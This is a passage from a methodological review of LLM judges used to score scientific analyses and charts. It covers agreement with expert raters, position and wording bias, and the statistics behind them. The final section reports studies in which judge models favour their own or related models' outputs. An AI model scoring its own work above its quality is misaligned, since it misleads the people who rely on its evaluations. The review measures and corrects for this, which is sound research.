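These are strong correlations, but an average error of about 1.5 points is large enough to matter if the scores are used to decide which images pass. The correlations are also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. If all 65 scores were independent, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's correlation would run from 0.70 to 0.88. But scores for the same image probably rise and fall together, since an agent that fails to load the data will fail most criteria. If they moved together perfectly, the study would have only 21 independent observations, and the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.92.

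Ai and colleagues excluded two of the twelve experts from the comparison after finding that removing either one noticeably raised agreement among the others. Excluding both raised alpha from 0.669 to 0.719. They describe this as moving the panel from insufficient reliability to a level that permits tentative conclusions, but the full panel already met the usual threshold for that level, 0.667.

Removing experts because they disagree is risky. An outlier may be careless, but may also have noticed something the others missed, and Ai and colleagues say that disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in background. Two experts out of twelve can't move an average very far, so the correlations with the full panel may be similar, and publishing both sets would show whether they are.

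The judges' alpha was 0.817, higher than the experts', but this comparison is misleading because the 15 sets of judge scores came from only three models. Of the 105 pairs of score sets, 30 compare a model with itself. If each model had repeated its scores exactly, all the disagreement would have come from the other 75 pairs, and alpha between different models would have been about 0.74. The real value is probably between 0.74 and 0.82, so the models may agree with one another only slightly more than the ten remaining experts do.

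All 21 images came from agents running the same model, so the study can't show whether the judges are equally strict with different systems. For a benchmark that ranks agents, knowing this matters more than a high overall correlation.

### Why a judge can seem to beat the experts

*AstroVisBench* had five astronomers label plots for 30 tasks as having no error, a minor error or a major error. The average Spearman correlation between two astronomers was 0.69. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.82 with the astronomers' average. These figures don't show that the judge is more reliable than an astronomer, because the judge was compared with the group's average, while each astronomer was compared with other individuals.

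The two numbers measure different things. Each astronomer's labels reflect both a view the group shares and personal habits and mistakes. The habits and mistakes of both people affect a comparison between two astronomers, whereas averaging five astronomers' labels cancels much of this variation. The average is therefore easier for a human or a model to match than one astronomer's labels.

A simple model shows how much easier. Suppose every pair of experts has a correlation of ρ and their individual deviations are independent. Another expert of the same quality would then have an expected correlation with the average of k experts of

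ρ / √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

A judge that matched the experts' shared view exactly would have a correlation of

√ρ / √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The table gives both values for ρ = 0.69.

| Experts in the average | Another expert | A judge that matches the shared view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

A sixth astronomer should therefore reach a correlation of about 0.80, close to the judge's 0.82. The judge's score implies a correlation of about 0.71 with a single astronomer, compared with 0.69 between two astronomers. These figures are approximate because the formula is for Pearson correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have been about as good as another astronomer at this task.

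The same correction makes the visualization judges look slightly worse. After the two exclusions, the intraclass correlation between individual experts was 0.723. By the formula, another expert's scores would have a correlation of about 0.83 with the average of ten experts, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for the three judges. The judges also had an advantage over a single expert, who gives only one set of scores, because the researchers averaged five runs of each model, which cancels some of its random variation. Ai and colleagues say that the judges' correlations with humans approach the agreement among humans. This is roughly fair, but it compares the judges' agreement with an average to the agreement between individual experts.

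A simple way to avoid the problem is to remove one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the remaining experts.

Another weakness is that *AstroVisBench* tried five models as judges and chose the one with the highest correlation on the same 30 tasks it used to report the judge's quality. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how good it is. The astronomers also labelled plots for another 105 tasks, though not all five labelled each task, and these labels could be used to test the chosen judge separately.

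A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how researchers combine the experts' labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a correlation of 0.75 with the astronomers' average but only 0.59 with their majority label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correlations of 0.82 and 0.83. Reporting only the correlation with the average would make Haiku, the weaker judge, look more dependable than it was.

### Raters with and without the rubric

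If experts use the judge's rubric, their agreement with the judge shows whether it applies the rubric as people do, but not whether the rubric is good, because both the experts and the judge will tend to overlook whatever the rubric omits.

Patel, Hupkes and Strader tested both at once in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026). They gave three models tools for producing images, audio and video, and collected 1,499 outputs. A judge graded each output against criteria that people had written for the request, while human annotators scored the outputs without seeing the criteria. The judge and the annotators agreed on 70.8% of outputs, with a Scott's pi of 0.41. Like kappa, Scott's pi corrects for chance agreement, but it uses the two raters' pooled rate for each verdict. Agreement was lowest for images, at 66.5%, and highest for video, at 74.4%.

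Patel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to mistakes by the judge and partly to the difficulty of writing criteria for open-ended requests. The annotators also saw the model's full response, whereas the judge considered one type of output at a time. The result is therefore a harsh measure of the judge alone, but it comes closer to showing developers whether people will find high-scoring outputs good. For scientific figures, a study could separate the causes by giving half of the experts the rubric and asking the other half to judge without it.

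*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a shared rubric in a test without images. In its conversations, an assistant has to clarify an incomplete or contradictory request for a computational study. One expert scored 80 conversations without seeing the judges' scores. All three judges agreed with the expert on 87.5% of conversations about whether the final specification resolved the problem. Agreement was lower, at 71.2% to 76.2%, on whether the assistant had also raised the problem with the user before resolving it.

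If half of the conversations had passed each check, these figures would correspond to kappas of 0.75 for the first question and about 0.43 to 0.53 for the second. The actual values depend on the pass rates. Somasekharan and colleagues chose the sample to include successes and several types of failure in roughly fixed proportions, so a judge couldn't achieve high agreement by giving nearly every conversation the same verdict.

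One of the disagreements shows why the second question is harder. A user asked for a calculation applying Bernoulli's equation across a hydraulic jump, where fast, shallow water abruptly becomes slower and deeper. The equation assumes that no energy is lost, but a hydraulic jump dissipates a lot of it. The assistant pointed this out and asked how to account for the loss, and the user switched to the momentum equation. The expert and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the assistant credit for raising the contradiction. GPT-5.2 did not, apparently because the assistant's next question was about something else. The conversation contained everything needed for the right verdict, but the judge had to connect a question, a reply and a later change to the specification.

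With only one expert, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judges. The expert flagged five of the 80 conversations as ambiguous under the rubric, and a second expert might have scored some of them differently. Somasekharan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the results as agreement with a single expert.

### Charts without a reference

The judges did much worse in *VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies. It has human scores for 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. Three crowdworkers rated each one from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how faithfully it represents the data, how readable it is and how well its colours work together. An algorithm proposed corrections where the ratings conflicted, and three experts reviewed every case. The researchers then tested models on 648 of the images. The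 human scores averaged 3.13.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation for data fidelity | Mean absolute error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.428 | 0.255 | 0.553 | 3.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.610 | 3.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.465 | 0.393 | 0.622 | 3.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.265 | 0.178 | 0.662 | 3.02 |
| Finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.687 | 0.574 | 0.421 | 3.11 |

GPT-5 had the smallest average error of the models without special training, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the order of human scores better. GPT-5's error is smaller at least partly because its average score is closer to the human average. A study that reported only average error could therefore recommend a different judge from one that reported only rank agreement.

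Several differences could explain why these correlations are much lower than the 0.76 to 0.81 for scientific visualizations. The judges of scientific visualizations were newer models and had a reference image and specific criteria for each task. In VisJudge-Bench, the judges had neither a reference image nor the underlying data, and some of the questions were about taste. Even "data fidelity" covered only distortions visible in the image, such as a truncated axis. On dashboards, the correlation between GPT-5's data fidelity scores and people's was about zero.

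Most of the models were more lenient than people, but Anagent's judge was harsher than its experts. Severity depends on the model, the rubric and the material, so a correction from one study can't be applied to another.

The finetuned judge suggests that human ratings can improve a judge as well as test it. Before training on 2,163 of the rated images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a correlation of only 0.341. Some of the improvement may come from learning these raters' conventions, since the test images' ratings came from the same process. But Xie and colleagues also used the judge to give feedback to a plotting agent. Averaged over seven models, this feedback raised the agent's score by 6.1 points, while feedback from the model before finetuning lowered it by 2.4.

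### What a sufficient check requires

Sample size is the easiest requirement to specify. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for three possible results, assuming that the outputs are independent.

| Outputs | Agreement of 80% | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% to 94% | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 74% to 86% | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
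| 400 | 76% to 84% | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

Thirty outputs are enough to expose a very bad judge but not to choose between two decent ones. About 200 is a reasonable minimum for a judge whose scores will appear in a paper. Several criteria for the same image don't count as separate outputs. The sample should include every system the study will compare, or at least several that differ in quality and style, because a judge can be accurate on average but score one system too high. It should also cover every kind of judgment the judge will make. For example, a recommendation for what to study next has no reference answer, so a good result on values and colours doesn't show that a judge can assess recommendations.

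At least three experts in the relevant field should rate each output independently, without knowing which system produced it or what score the judge gave. Any authors' passages in the sample should be mixed in without labels. Three ratings for each of 200 outputs make 600 ratings, a third of the number Guo and colleagues collected. Their study was therefore large enough, and publishing the individual scores would make it much more valuable.

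Before seeing the results, researchers should decide how to handle experts who disagree with the rest. Discussion can improve the reference labels, but researchers still need the original ratings to measure how much the experts agreed. If they use expert ratings to choose a model or adjust a prompt, they should set aside separate outputs for the final test.

The report should give item-level agreement for each dimension, both across all outputs and within each system. It should also give the average difference between the judge's and the experts' scores for each system. Scoring every system three points too low would not affect comparisons between them, but doing so for only one could reverse a close ranking. For grades of 0, 1 and 2, a three-by-three table of the judge's grades against the experts' would show whether the judge mostly differs from the experts by one grade or gives full marks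 to analyses they consider wrong.

The baseline for the judge's agreement with experts is how well a left-out expert agrees with the others. No fixed correlation or kappa is sufficient for every purpose. A judge that performs slightly worse than another expert may be good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of outputs, but not for deciding whether a single analysis can go into a paper without review.

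The check has to be repeated when the judge model changes, even if the replacement is newer. In *AstroVisBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correlated at 0.72 with the astronomers' average, compared with 0.82 for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues name both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, but their expert study covers only GPT-4.1-mini. Repeating the check is cheap once the expert ratings exist, because only the judge has to score the outputs again. Even at Guo and colleagues' rate, 200 outputs would cost only $90. New expert ratings are needed when the agents improve so much that the old outputs no longer contain the kinds of errors the judge needs to catch.

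## Effects of position, order and wording

Expert ratings show how well a judge works with one arrangement of its prompt, but the same material in another arrangement can produce a different verdict. When a judge compares two or more candidates, the prompt has to list them in some order. A pointwise prompt has only one candidate, but its other parts are still ordered. For example, Anagent's judge always reads the authors' passage before the agent's paragraph, and always grades accuracy first and faithfulness last. A judge of visualizations receives the reference image and the agent's image one after the other, and a judge that chooses between labels, such as the three error levels in *AstroVisBench*, also reads the labels in some order.

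Position, order and wording have nothing to do with the quality of the analysis. Researchers call it *position bias* when an output's place in the prompt changes the verdict.

### One hundred pairs in both orders

Suppose two agents, A and B, each write a paragraph about each of 100 figures, and a judge compares the two paragraphs for each figure. It judges each pair twice, once with A's paragraph first and once with B's first, and has to pick a winner each time.

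| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 40 |
| B wins both times | 25 |
| The paragraph placed first wins both times | 30 |
| The paragraph placed second wins both times | 5 |

When A is shown first, it wins 70 of the 100 pairs, 40 that it wins in either order and 30 that it wins only when first. When B is shown first, A wins 45, the same 40 plus 5 that it wins only when second. A study that always showed A first would report a clear win for A, and one that always showed B first would report a narrow loss. A's average win rate over both orders is 57.5%, and the judge picks the same winner in both orders for only 65 of the 100 pairs.

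The false result also looks more certain than the fair one. The 95% interval around 70% runs from about 61% to 79%, well above the 50% that would mean a tie. The interval around the average of 57.5% runs from about 50% to 65%, so these data barely show that A is better.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, define three measures for this kind of experiment:

- *Repetition stability* is the share of repeated runs of an identical prompt that give the most common verdict, averaged over prompts.
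- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders. It is 0.65 in the example. Other studies report the remainder, 0.35, as the *flip rate*.
- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the flips. It is −1 if the first position always wins, 1 if the second always wins, and 0 if the flips are balanced.

The formula for preference fairness looks complicated. If p is the number of pairs in which the first position wins both times and r is the number in which the second does, the raw score is

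r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p),

which Shi and colleagues then rescale to run from −1 to 1. But the raw score simplifies to r − p, so preference fairness is just the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs. In the example it is (5 − 30)/100, or −0.25.

We can calculate how often a judge flips towards each position from its published position consistency and preference fairness. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.76 for position consistency and −0.12 for preference fairness. It therefore flipped on 24% of pairs, towards the first position on about 18% of pairs and towards the second on about 6%.

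Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a collection of software development tasks, in more than 150,000 evaluations. Most judges gave consistent verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, even at temperature 1, so random variation can't explain why verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Gemini 1.5 Flash always gave the same verdict on a repeated MT-Bench prompt, but it chose a different winner in a third of the pairs after the swap.

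The direction of the bias depended on the task as well as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second position on DevBench (0.22). A correction calculated on one kind of material may therefore make scores worse on another. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the individual numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Four of the judges also picked the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 with pairs to 0.68 with lists of three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. However, a judge choosing at random would pick the same winner in both orders for half of all pairs, but in all three arrangements for only one in nine lists. Correcting for chance as kappa does changes GPT-4o's scores to 0.52 for pairs and 0.64 for lists, so it may have been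 no worse with lists. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency still falls, from 0.40 to 0.26.

### Close contests

Shi and colleagues report that judges were more consistent when one candidate was much better than the other, and that prompt length made little difference. The first finding is plausible, but it follows partly from how they measure the quality gap. They calculate the gap from the judge's own verdicts, as the distance between a candidate's win rate and 50%, and count each inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that was inconsistent on every pair would give every candidate a win rate of 50% and a gap of zero, however different the answers were. A gap of 40 points requires at least 80% of the verdicts to be consistent.

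An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the difficulty directly. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested five models on 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers shown in both orders. In the easiest version, the models also saw a passage containing the right answer. A harder version left out the passage, and the hardest offered two irrelevant answers, so there was no reason to prefer either. Position bias was almost absent in the easiest version and grew steeply as the choice became less certain. The models were answering questions, not grading other systems, but the comparison supports the idea that position matters most when the content gives little basis for a decision.

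### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

Norman and colleagues measured both properties for 17 of their 21 judges. They measured test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs at temperature 0. JudgeBench, the harder of the two collections, has 350 items with objectively correct answers, many in mathematics and coding.

| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench | Flips, JudgeBench |
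|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the study, but more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Across all 17 judges, the correlation between repeatability and how often MT-Bench verdicts flip when the answers are swapped is only about −0.2. Running the same prompt five times therefore gives almost no information about a judge's sensitivity to answer order.

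The two strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, flip less on the harder collection, JudgeBench, while GPT-4o-mini flips three times as often. This fits the explanation that judges rely on position when they are uncertain. The two strongest judges picked the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench items, so these decisions were easy for them. GPT-4o-mini did so on only 68%, and seems to have relied on position when it could not identify the correct answer.

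The study's main measure of position bias, the distance between one position's win rate and one half, is harder to interpret. Without ties, it can be at most half the flip rate, because each flipped pair gives one position only one extra win in two verdicts. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9% therefore limits its bias to 0.095, but Norman and colleagues report 0.192. The published bias exceeds half the flip rate for 9 of the 17 judges.

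Ties may have entered the calculation, or the number may be the difference between the two positions' win rates, in which case Qwen's favoured position won about 60% of the time, not 69%. Either way, the flip rates independently show that the bias is real, and they are safer to quote.

The uncertainty also affects the paper's advice to check that a highly repeatable judge has a position bias below 0.10. By the stated definition, a judge could reverse its verdict on a fifth of all pairs and still pass this check.

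### Nearly half of verdicts, or almost none

Lech Mazur (2026) reported on X a test in which models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, in both orders. The median model changed its choice when the order was reversed in 45% of decisive pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choice. GPT-5.4 did so in 66%, which means that position often determined its choice. On average, the models picked the story shown first 63% of the time.

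Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges and found position bias of at most 0.04. He calls this negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning has largely removed position bias.

The two studies use different measures. Soumik's number is the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second. Mazur's 63% is 0.26 on that scale. This conversion narrows the gap between the two results, but they still differ by a factor of more than six.

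A larger difference is that Soumik used 50 pairs of identical answers and let the judge declare a tie. A judge that notices the two texts are the same will call nearly all of them ties, so the measured bias will be close to zero. Because this measure captures only a net preference for one side, it would also be zero for a judge that chose the first answer in half of the pairs and the second in the other half.

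The same paper contains evidence that order did matter to these judges. On 400 ordinary MT-Bench pairs, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 4% to 17%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 24% to 33%. Order therefore affected at least 8% to 18% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The true rates could be higher because a pair that was already a tie in the first order can't add to the increase. Soumik calls this position sensitivity to distinguish it from position bias, but both affect whether a verdict can be trusted.

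| Material | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers, ties allowed | Soumik | Net preference of at most 0.04 |
| Different answers, MT-Bench | Soumik | At least 8% to 18% flips |
| Different answers, MT-Bench | Norman and colleagues | 3.5% to 18.9% flips |
| Lightly edited stories | Mazur | Median of 45% flips, up to 66% |

When results are expressed as flip rates, the studies of MT-Bench agree fairly well, and only the edited stories stand out. GPT-5.4 appears in two of these tests, with 11.4% flips on MT-Bench and 66% on the stories. Part of the difference could arise because Mazur counts only decisive pairs. For that to explain all of it, GPT-5.4 would need to have been decisive on only about one story pair in six, which seems unlikely because Mazur singles out another model's coverage of 55% as low. Mazur also ran GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, which did not prevent the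 flips, while Norman and colleagues switched its reasoning off.

Closeness therefore explains much of the conflict, but bias does not simply rise with similarity. Identical answers produced almost no bias, because they are easy to judge: "tie" is plainly right. With a lightly edited story, the judge can detect the change but has little basis for preferring either version. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the same judges identical texts, light edits and independent answers under one prompt, and reporting flips and ties for each.

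In scientific analysis, comparing two drafts of the same paragraph, such as Anagent's text before and after its critic's advice, is much riskier than comparing a strong agent's output with a weak one's. Most of the wording in the two drafts will be the same, and the judge may have to decide whether one changed sentence is an improvement.

Position can also affect scores. When Mazur's models rated both stories in a pair from 1 to 7, being shown first raised a story's score by an average of 0.26 points. That is about 4% of the scale, and more than the difference between several of the untrained models that Guo and colleagues compared. Guo and colleagues' judge avoided this problem by grading each paragraph in a separate prompt.

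### Images, criteria and the stability score

Ai and colleagues addressed order in two ways when they built SciVisAgentBench. They shuffle the criteria between trials, so that no criterion always comes first. They also tested their judges under changes to the wording of the criteria, the description of the scale, the order of the images and whether the reference image was visible. They summarize the results in a *stability score*:

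S = 1 − (average of σᵢ) / 11,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the scores for case i, and 11 is the number of possible scores from 0 to 10.

| Judge | Average standard deviation | Stability score | Rescaled so that random scores give 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.271 | 0.975 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.441 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.778 | 0.929 | 0.75 |

These scores are high partly because of how stability is scaled. Whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, so a judge that ignored the images and scored at random would have a stability of about 0.71. One that alternated between 0 and 10 would still get about 0.55. The last column divides the standard deviation by 3.16 instead of 11. The judges remain far better than random on this scale, and the differences between them are easier to see.

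A judge can easily be more stable than random scores drawn from the full scale. One that picked a number from 7 to 10 at random for every image would have a stability of 0.90, and one that always answered 8 would have a perfect 1. The variation between repeated scores for one image is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between images. The intraclass correlation accounts for both, and Ai and colleagues could calculate it for each judge from the same data.

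The stability score is also unsuitable for detecting an effect of image order. Suppose that showing the agent's image first raised every score by one point, and that half of the trials used each order. The standard deviation would be 0.5 and the stability 0.95, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's actual result. A one-point shift could easily change which images pass, but the stability score would not reveal it.

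The published values may not include the changes of order. Ai and colleagues define the standard deviation as running across all the altered conditions, but the caption of their results mentions only five repeated trials. The median standard deviations, 0.447 for GPT-5.2 and 0.548 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are exactly what five whole-number scores give when one or two of them differ from the rest by a point. The values therefore seem to be based on five scores per item, which may all come from runs of the same prompt.

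A small test can measure the effect of image order directly. The judge scores 50 agent images with the reference first and again with the reference second, and each image keeps its label so that the reference is always identified. The test measures the average change in score, including its sign. If the changes have a standard deviation of one point, their average has a standard error of only 0.14, so a shift of half a point would be obvious. The test should cover each agent separately because an order effect can alter the ranking only if it differs between agents. For example, an effect that appears only for images close to the reference would favour some agents over others.

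The order of criteria needs a similar check, because early grades can influence later ones. Five criteria have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put each criterion in each position once. If the average accuracy grade is the same in first position as in last, a fixed order is harmless. Shuffling spreads an order effect evenly over the criteria, but it adds some noise and doesn't remove the effect from any single score.

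### Wording

Small changes to the instructions can affect verdicts as much as order does. Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the 400 MT-Bench pairs twice, once with a minimal prompt and once with an instruction to analyse the answers step by step before judging. With the added instruction, ties fell from 98 to 14, and agreement with the human labels rose from 58.0% to 65.2%. People had called 97 of these pairs ties, so the minimal prompt produced almost the right number of ties, but often on the wrong pairs.

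A prompt that improves agreement on one benchmark can reduce it on another. A five-part rubric raised Llama 3.3 70B's agreement on MT-Bench from 65.0% to 67.2%, but lowered it from 66.5% to 58.5% on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing.

Telling the judge to be fair doesn't reliably remove bias. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a post by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that an instruction against bias had different effects under different labelling schemes. In one fairly balanced setup, adding it reduced choices of option "A" to 26.6%, which introduced a new bias. For ambiguous items, some models changed their classification every time CIP altered the prompt template or the order of the categories. A figure on the border between a minor and a major error is also an ambiguous item.

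Researchers can compare prompt templates before choosing one. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to an R package for comparing pieces of writing, describes a simple procedure in which they write several templates, build every pair in forward and reversed order, and run each template on both sets with each model. Having the fewest verdicts that change with the order is not enough reason to choose a template, because a judge that calls everything a tie never changes its verdict. The chosen template should also agree well with expert ratings on outputs that were not used to choose it.

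### Remedies and their costs

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, from 190 to 380 per figure for Anagent's 20 configurations. This can still be inexpensive. Soumik reports a cost of about $0.001 per pair for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4, with both orders included. At those prices, judging 300 figures would cost about $57 with Gemini or $855 with Claude, plus the cost of images.

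Randomizing the order requires no extra calls and is enough for comparing two agents' averages. In the example of 100 pairs, judging each pair in both orders gives a standard error of about 4.0 points. Using the same 200 calls to judge 200 different pairs once, each in a random order, would reduce it to about 3.5. A team with plenty of outputs is therefore better off judging more pairs once and using both orders only on a subset, to measure the flip rate. When individual verdicts matter, such as when choosing which draft to keep, the team needs to judge every pair in both orders.

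When a judge's choice flips with the order of the two answers, the usual rule is to call the pair a tie. The rule's apparent effect depends heavily on how a study scores ties. In Soumik's tests, it raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points but lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so additional ties were often correct. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counted as a mistake, even though the judge had picked the right answer in one of the two orders. Counting a flipped pair as half a win for each side would remove most of this penalty. When a decision is required, an expert can review the flipped pairs, which are also where expert time is most useful.

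Better prompts may reduce flips less than they seem to. With both orders and the tie rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had 131 ties using the minimal prompt and 50 using a prompt with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer disagreements between the two orders, but step-by-step reasoning had already cut the ties in a single order from 98 to 14. Swapping the order therefore added 33 ties with the minimal prompt and about 36 with the stronger one, which suggests that Claude flipped about as often with both prompts.

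A judge that is allowed to declare a tie can avoid arbitrary choices, but it can also achieve a low flip rate more easily. MiMo V2 Pro, a model from Xiaomi, had the lowest flip rate in Mazur's test, at 20%, but its coverage, the share of pairs on which it made a decision, was only 55%. Reports should always give coverage alongside the flip rate.

Balancing everything in a longer list quickly requires many judgements, since even four candidates have 24 possible orders. Four rotations put each candidate in each place once, but they leave most neighbours the same, so an agent whose paragraph usually follows a very weak one may still benefit from the contrast. Random orders also vary the neighbours.

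Swapping the order of the paragraphs cannot correct a preference for a feature of the text itself, such as length or formatting. The preferred paragraph wins in both orders, and the verdict counts as consistent. The same happens when the judge misreads the figure, or when both paragraphs contain an error that the judge does not detect.

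## Preference for the judge's own outputs and those of related models

Some preferences depend on which model wrote the text, so changing the order of the outputs doesn't remove them. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards outputs of related models, such as those from the same developer or with the same training data. Both can distort a benchmark that compares agents built on different models, because one of those models may be the judge or related to it.

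A judge that scores its own outputs higher than others may simply be right. Suppose it gives its own figure analyses an average of 7.8 out of 10 and other models' analyses 7.0, while independent experts give the same two sets 7.5 and 7.0. The bias is

(7.8 − 7.0) − (7.5 − 7.0) = 0.3,

so 0.5 of the 0.8 gap reflects better analyses and 0.3 reflects preference. The experts' severity doesn't matter, since ratings of 6.5 and 6.0 would give the same result.

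The subtraction can still mislead if the judge spreads its scores more widely than the experts do. A judge that multiplied every difference in quality by 1.6 would turn the experts' 0.5 into 0.8 without favouring any system. If the judge also puts two systems unrelated to it 0.8 apart where the experts put them 0.5 apart, there is no sign of self-preference.

### Gold judgments as the baseline

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's preference for its own answers with the *DBG score*. Two models answer the same instruction, and one of them judges which answer is better. The score is the win rate this judge gives its own answers minus the win rate they get from a vote among three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The paper uses this vote as the "gold" measure of quality because experts are expensive.

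Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct shows why the baseline is necessary. It preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, whereas Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, giving Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points. If anything, Qwen underrated its own answers, though the two models' rates alone would suggest a slight bias toward them.

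This design controls for quality only as well as the gold judges measure it. On 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time (a kappa of about 0.43). Their errors pull win rates towards 50%. If a judge's answers are really better in 80% of pairs and the gold verdict is wrong in 20% of pairs, the gold win rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A judge that made no mistakes would then appear to favour itself by 12 percentage points.

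A weak judge's errors have a similar effect. If a model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time but it picks winners at random, it will give itself a win rate of 50% and a DBG score of 45 points with no self-preference. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14B model's was 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the small model's errors as a judge could also explain its high score.

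In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that competitor, and repeated the comparison. Any self-preference should appear as a difference between the two probabilities. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions.

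| Model size | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The first measure falls as the models grow, but the excess rises. Small models seem to choose their own bad answers because they can't tell that the answers are bad. The 32B model makes far fewer mistakes, but it is about twice as likely to choose a worse answer when that answer is its own.

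On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues measured remained after this correction. Negative results offset positive ones in that average, so individual judges can still have a large bias. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B kept 23.3 of its original 65.4 points of self-preference. The correction may also remove too much, because some of the replacement answers for a Qwen judge probably came from other Qwen models. A preference for the whole family would then count as part of the baseline.

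### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 general questions. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

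The bias is how often the judge chooses its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline, which is how often it chooses a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, with a bias of 0.307 (74.1% minus 43.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, with a bias of −0.229 (19.3% minus 42.2%). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no significant bias.

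Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could recognize the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. LongCat-Flash-Chat was right on 87% of these pairs, the highest share of all 20 models. Grok 4 Fast was right on 85% and had a bias of only 0.035, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 84%. A judge's ability to recognize a much better answer is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will treat its own answers fairly.

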